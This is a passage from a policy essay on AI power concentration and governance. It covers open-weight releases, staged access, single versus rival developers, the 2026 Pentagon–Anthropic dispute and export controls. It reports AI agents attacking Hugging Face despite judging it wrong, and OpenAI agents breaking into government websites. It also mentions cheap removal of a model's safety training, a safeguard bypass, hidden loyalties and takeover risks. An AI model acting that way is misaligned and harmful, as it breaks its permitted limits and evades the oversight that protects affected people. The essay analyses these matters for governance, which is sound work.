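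But the weights are only part of what makes a developer powerful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that companies often call a model "open" while withholding the training data and other important components. Users can modify such a model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or fully check how its makers trained it.

They also need computing power. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 13 chips. A hospital might be able to afford enough chips for one copy, but a company with 100,000 chips could run nearly 7,700 copies of the same model.

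The cost of computing also prevents some dangerous people from misusing AI. Tse and colleagues think that running and altering the largest open-weight models takes enough money and skill that the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That is only partly reassuring, because those attackers include hostile states and large criminal groups, and a smaller group may be able to rent chips.

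Open release reduces concentration in the long run only if someone keeps releasing models close to the frontier. A developer can release its models' weights for years, attract users and then keep a much better model private. People would still have the old model, but it would protect them less as the developer's new one improved.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can release a closed model later, but once people have downloaded it, the developer can't recall, monitor, update or shut down their copies.

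Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed this training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Tests of the original model therefore show little about how an altered copy will behave. People can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model for a harmless purpose.

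Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. They may deter an established business that a court can fine, but they won't stop a terrorist. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese organisations had used Meta's models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

Because open release is permanent, it can make sense to delay it even when a model is probably safe. Suppose release would bring one unit of benefit each year, but there is a 5% chance that the model would enable a disaster that does 100 units of harm. If a year of testing could show whether it would, waiting would lose one unit of benefit and avoid an expected five units of harm. Waiting would prevent very little harm if people could already download a similarly capable model, as with gpt-oss-120b.

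### Between open and closed

In a *staged release*, a developer widens access step by step as it learns more. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos to selected organisations in April and released Fable 5 to the public in June. The method gives defenders time and lets the developer stop if something goes wrong. Its weakness is that the developer decides when to widen access, and may delay if it profits from keeping access exclusive. A published timetable would help, especially if the company had to justify delays to someone independent.

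Özcan and colleagues would make a model's openness depend on how well its developer has shown that the risks are manageable. This seems sensible, but when they wrote in July 2025, developers had no common standard. One company could judge a model too dangerous to open while another published something similar after hardly any testing.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers, with regulators or other independent bodies deciding which systems belong in each:

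- small models for education, which anyone could download
- stronger models for research and business, with more identity checks and monitoring as capability rises
- frontier models, which only vetted organisations could use, through a service that records what they do

Letting only vetted organisations use the strongest models, while keeping weaker AI widely available, would make attacks with the strongest models easier to trace. But it would also make concentration official, because a permanent list of organisations would have better AI than everyone else. Whoever controlled the list could favour friends and exclude critics. The system would also need nearly every country's cooperation, since one open release of an equally strong model would make the restriction pointless.

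Giving trusted defenders access first is easier to justify, because it can be temporary and they use it to protect others. This worked reasonably well for Mozilla. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the best cyber tools, and vetting alone can't make access on that scale safe. Suppose vetting cuts each holder's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. With 200 holders, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2% a year, but with 100,000 a disaster would be almost certain. Access on that scale would need safeguards that prevent most misuse even by vetted users. In June 2026, Anthropic said it didn't have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

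### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra wants to require AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally to anyone who will pay for it. If a company used a model to plan strategy or speed up its research, its competitors, the government and journalists could use the same model. They could check what it can do and defend themselves with AI as good as the company's. Selling access, unlike releasing the model openly, would let the company monitor users and ban those who abused it.

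The rule conflicts with what Anthropic did with Mythos. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in April 2026 between selling Mythos Preview to the public before its safeguards were ready and giving up its own use of the model. Criminals could have bought the model if it had been on sale, and defenders would have lost their head start if Anthropic had stopped using it.

Lawmakers could let companies sell a version with extra safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the companies would still have abilities that their customers lacked, including the ones most useful for attacking those customers. Lawmakers could instead let companies delay sales by, say, three months while vetted defenders have access. That might be a good compromise at the current pace of progress, but during an intelligence explosion, a company might gain a decisive lead within those three months.

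A company could also obey the rule without giving up much. It could charge a price that almost nobody could pay, or offer so little computing power that customers could run only a few copies while it ran millions. It might keep developing a model in secret and claim it was only testing the model, not using it. Cotra says an independent organisation would have to check that companies complied. It would need to see which models employees used, how much computing power they used and what customers could actually buy.

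A narrower rule might avoid some of these problems. It would require a company to share each new internal model promptly with several independent organisations, such as government testers, outside researchers and a few competitors, and to offer it to the public once safeguards were ready. Criminals wouldn't get early access, and the company's leaders wouldn't be the only people who knew what the model could do. This rule would give less protection than Cotra's version if those organisations were friendly with the company, so the company shouldn't choose them.

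## Are people safer with rival companies, one joint project or state control?

Rules about access only apply once a powerful model exists, so it also matters who builds it. Rival companies could keep building these models, the leading developers could merge into one project, or the state could take control. State control could mean anything from approving each model to owning the companies. The safest option is probably rival companies that all have to follow the same safety rules, provided the government can't use those rules to punish its critics. Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

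| Arrangement | Concentration | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Lowest, while several stay level | More places to steal models from, and more chances of a careless release | Less time for safety work |
| One joint project | Highest, with no equal to check it | Fewer people with access, but a bigger prize for spies | Less racing at home, possibly more with China |
| State control | Weaker companies, stronger executive | Officials can block dangerous releases, but may misuse AI themselves | Depends on officials' expertise and on whether they want to race |

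### Rival companies

Rival companies can limit one another's power. Each has experts who might notice if another company were hiding something, and each has to sell good AI to stay in business, which gives other people access to it. Cotra considered keeping several companies about equally capable so that none could overpower a government. She prefers other measures because this would be hard to do and because a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

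Suppose a company needs four months to check a new model for hidden aims. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can finish the checks and still be two months ahead. If the rival is one month behind and skips the checks, the company will end up three months behind, so it may be tempted to skip them too. A law that made both companies do the checks would remove the temptation, unless a company in another country was also close behind.

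There is some evidence that deadlines have already interfered with safety work. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a New York Times report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees had warned managers that new models were poorly monitored during tests. Managers told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. This doesn't prove that competition caused the attack, since a monopoly can have deadlines too. But a company has more to lose from missing a deadline if it has close rivals.

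Competition can also make AI safer. Companies may examine one another's products, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer systems because customers want them. Competition works best for problems customers can see. They will notice if an AI assistant deletes their files, but probably not if it has a secret loyalty, so competition is a poor substitute for inspection.

### One joint project

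80,000 Hours describes how concentration could reduce other risks. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. Catastrophic misuse would be less likely if only one group had dangerous capabilities. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce these risks without giving anyone so much power. A world with one developer might be fairly safe from war and misuse, but the struggle to become that developer could be dangerous, because countries and companies that expected to lose everything would take greater risks to avoid it.

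The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The paper concludes that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It presents this conclusion as a rough best guess, and states with more confidence that nobody should be sure a merger would be good.

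The best argument for a merger is that it could extend the lead over China, which would give the project more time to pause later. A single project could pool the West's chips and make faster progress. If a merger extended an American lead from six months to twelve, the project could spend ten months on safety and still be ahead.

But the merger might not extend the lead. China could respond by merging its own developers. The American project might become bureaucratic and less inventive, or China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause development.

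The effect on theft is uncertain too. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. A merger would therefore be more useful against terrorists and criminals than in a race between states.

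Merging the companies into one project would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove the competitors best able to expose wrongdoing. With no rivals to keep up with, the project wouldn't need to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world would probably have weaker systems. The project would also work very closely with the government. A president can't supervise ten companies as closely as one, so ten companies would keep more independence.

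The government could try to limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or by forbidding it from lobbying and from investing in news organisations. Researchers at Forethought doubt that such limits would last. Without competitors, the project wouldn't have to sell its AI to survive, as a company with rivals does, and it could persuade the government to drop the limits.

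The answer can depend on how bad someone thinks an AI takeover would be compared with a human dictatorship. Suppose rivalry brings a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 3% chance of a permanent dictatorship, while a single project brings an 8% chance of each. The single project is better only if a takeover would be more than 2.5 times as bad as the dictatorship. But if the project cut the chance of takeover to 4%, it would be better even if the two outcomes were equally bad. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say a higher estimate might change their conclusion.

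If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. This weakens the argument that a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get involved through contracts without owning anything.

Forethought researchers expect the quality of a project's design to matter more than the number of projects. They suggest two compromises. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share them with several private companies that would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. The second option seems safer, because several independent developers would still exist if the central body failed.

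Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also considers a project run jointly by several governments. Such a project would make it harder for one head of government to take control, but the governments would have to agree on who could use the AI and for what.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A reader commenting on Cotra's essay argued that governments are more likely to take over AI companies than to lose power to them. No government took over an AI company in 2026, but the American government used its power over AI companies several times.

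The first dispute was about who decides how soldiers and spies may use AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

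Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing laws hadn't anticipated. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department didn't want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited, according to the radio station WFMD. But officials objected to a supplier having a say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other companies "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

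Officials also worried that Anthropic might interfere with a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. A senior official wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the official had misunderstood the conversation.

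Each side worried about unaccountable power. If an army depends on one company's AI, the company's contract terms could become military policy without anyone voting for them. But a government that can ruin any supplier that sets limits has one less check on what it does. Anthropic's restrictions were a weak check even before the dispute, because they were only contract terms, and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop the Pentagon from breaking them.

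After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. A few days earlier, he had threatened to use a different law to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with declaring the company too dangerous to use.

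### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government no longer claimed otherwise. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a risk. Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

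On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority read a 2018 law on government purchasing as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even if its motives are good. Anthropic has no secret switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not open restrictions in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

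Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against a critic, while the majority in Washington thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favour three times since 2018. The court hadn't decided by November 20, so the second label remained in force.

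The courts restrained the government, but slowly and only in part. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. An AI-enabled coup would probably also begin in an emergency, when judges are most cautious about intervening.

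Competition didn't restrain the government either, and it made Anthropic easier to replace because Hegseth had other suppliers. Rivalry can keep any one company from dominating a customer, but companies can prevent a powerful customer from doing something harmful only if most of them refuse.

### The order to withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used *export controls*, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic, so the company shut the models off for everyone.

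The government said it feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to do this with Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't already get from other companies' models. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, but notes that Anthropic's deeper objection was to the procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a fair and open process set out in law. The company said it had instead received a verbal order that cited undisclosed concerns.

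The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for how serious such security failures are.

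Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected that the order really just continued the feud with Anthropic. That may be part of the explanation, but the government soon treated OpenAI similarly. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that under government pressure, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become normal.

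The June order shows that a state can stop a release quickly, which could be extremely valuable if a model were about to help someone start a pandemic. But the order cut off people who were using the models to find and fix security flaws. It also gave other countries a reason to build their own frontier models, which would spread AI capability more widely but add competitors to the race.

### Testing before release

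Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order on how the government would examine new frontier models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before sharing it with trusted partners. A classified test determines which models qualify. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

The order calls this arrangement voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a website on law and national security, points out that the president would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to require permits. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a compulsory licensing system from the start, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 later confirmed this. The Center for American Progress's *The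 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion, although the two think tanks have very different politics.

The government reportedly completed the detailed rules in early August but didn't publish them. Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, since attackers could use a published test to work out what to try. There is less reason to hide how long a review takes, who makes the decision, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

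These details determine how easily officials could abuse the system. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model loses money every day it can't sell it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could use this pressure to extract concessions. They might begin by asking for better security and end by asking the company to change what its model says about the president. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more positive. It argues that a reliable government test for dangerous capabilities would be useful under any system, including a compulsory one.

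### The companies' promise

On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen reports that it encourages companies to set up internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg explained that this meant each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise.

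Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with regulatory problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing self-regulation through a joint standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government.

Görgen is a critic of the industry, and some of his objections are stronger than others. Companies understand their models better than most officials do, so it is reasonable for them to help write technical standards. But a board is a poor check on a chief executive who controls it, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg chairs the board and holds most of the voting power.

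In about four months, the government went from shutting down two models to letting companies police themselves. By December 2026, it had shown it could put great pressure on any one company but had published few rules that applied to all of them. This combination is bad because it gives companies reason to fear officials while the public still has to rely on the companies' promises.

### Safeguards against more than one risk

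Some safeguards could help whether there were many developers or one, but they could also shift power in unwanted ways, depending on who enforces them. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

| Safeguard | Risks it mainly addresses | Who might enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law | All three | Independent testers and the courts |
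| Audits for hidden loyalties | Coups and AI takeover | Auditors who report to a public authority |
| Disclosure of internal capabilities | Concentration and loss of control | A regulator and the legislature |
| Whistleblower protection | All three | The courts |
| Several independent suppliers | Concentration and loss of control | Government departments that buy AI |
| A halt to superintelligence | Loss of control and extreme concentration | Governments, through a treaty |

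Cotra wants companies to train AI to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training it to do something else. An independent organisation would check that the companies complied. Military robots would then refuse to surround a parliament, and AI agents would refuse to help with fraud or break into other companies' computers. This would require better alignment than companies have now, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had identified this as wrong.

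An AI system that obeys the law can also fail to protect people from power. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and a system designed only to follow the law would have accepted that term. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law, and such a system would then help enforce it.

The AI would also have to decide what the law was. In September 2026, an AI system could have found one court that said the government had retaliated against Anthropic and another that said it hadn't. An AI that settled such questions itself would take over part of the judges' job, while one that always accepted the president's interpretation would make the president more powerful. A narrower rule might work better, under which AI refuses serious and obviously illegal acts and leaves disputed cases to the courts.

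**Audits for hidden loyalties.** 80,000 Hours considers work on auditing models for hidden aims fairly safe to promote, because someone who wants power would find it hard to misuse. However, a weak audit could persuade an army to trust a disloyal system. Auditors also need deep access to a model, so a dishonest auditor might steal or tamper with it. It would help if different bodies chose several auditors and none of them reported only to the company's board.

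Governments and the public can't prepare for AI capabilities they don't know about, and a company may not notice what its own AI has done. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the American financial regulator, and that OpenAI learned of this from Transluce, an independent laboratory. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, wants companies to be required to report serious incidents and reveal more about the AI they use internally.

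Disclosure could show competitors what is possible, which might speed up the race. If only the president's staff received the reports, they would know far more than Congress. Sending the reports to Congress and independent auditors as well would reduce that advantage.

Whistleblower protection could help because employees may be the first to notice a plot, a secret loyalty or a dangerous shortcut. If a plot involved 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If legal protection doubled each person's chance, the total would rise to about 99%. But if AI did most of the work and only three people knew, protection would raise the total from 27% to 49%. That is a larger gain, but the plot would still have about an even chance of staying secret.

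Whistleblowers need to be able to report to a body outside the executive, in case officials are part of the plot. The law should protect only reports to suitable bodies, so that nobody can claim protection for publishing instructions for a weapon. Companies might respond to stronger protection by telling fewer employees about sensitive work, which would leave fewer people able to report it.

Buying AI from several companies limits the damage that any one chief executive or flawed model can do, but it also increases the number of leaders who might attempt a coup. If each supplier has a 2% chance of having a leader who plans one, the chance that at least one of five suppliers does is about 10%. Davidson thinks that 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and five equal suppliers would each control 20%. Using several suppliers therefore makes people safer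 only if the other suppliers' systems would resist.

Departments that buy AI could require this, but they might prefer one cheap and obedient supplier, so a legislature may have to make them do so. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that no single government controls all the computing power, although this would give thieves more sites to attack.

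**A halt to superintelligence.** Another reader of Cotra's essay asked whether it would be better to stop before AI can do AI research as well as people can. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Without superintelligence, nobody could lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. A halt would do much less about cyberattacks, deepfakes or surveillance, because people could still use existing models.

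Governments would have to enforce it together, probably by monitoring advanced chips and large data centres, and each would worry that another was cheating. A government might also exempt its own secret project. That could be worse than open competition, because the project would have no rivals and few outsiders would know about it.

A temporary halt could also make AI advance faster afterwards than it would have without the halt. If the world's computing power kept doubling every year, developers would have eight times as much after a three-year halt. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well, but they would need even more control over the industry to do so.
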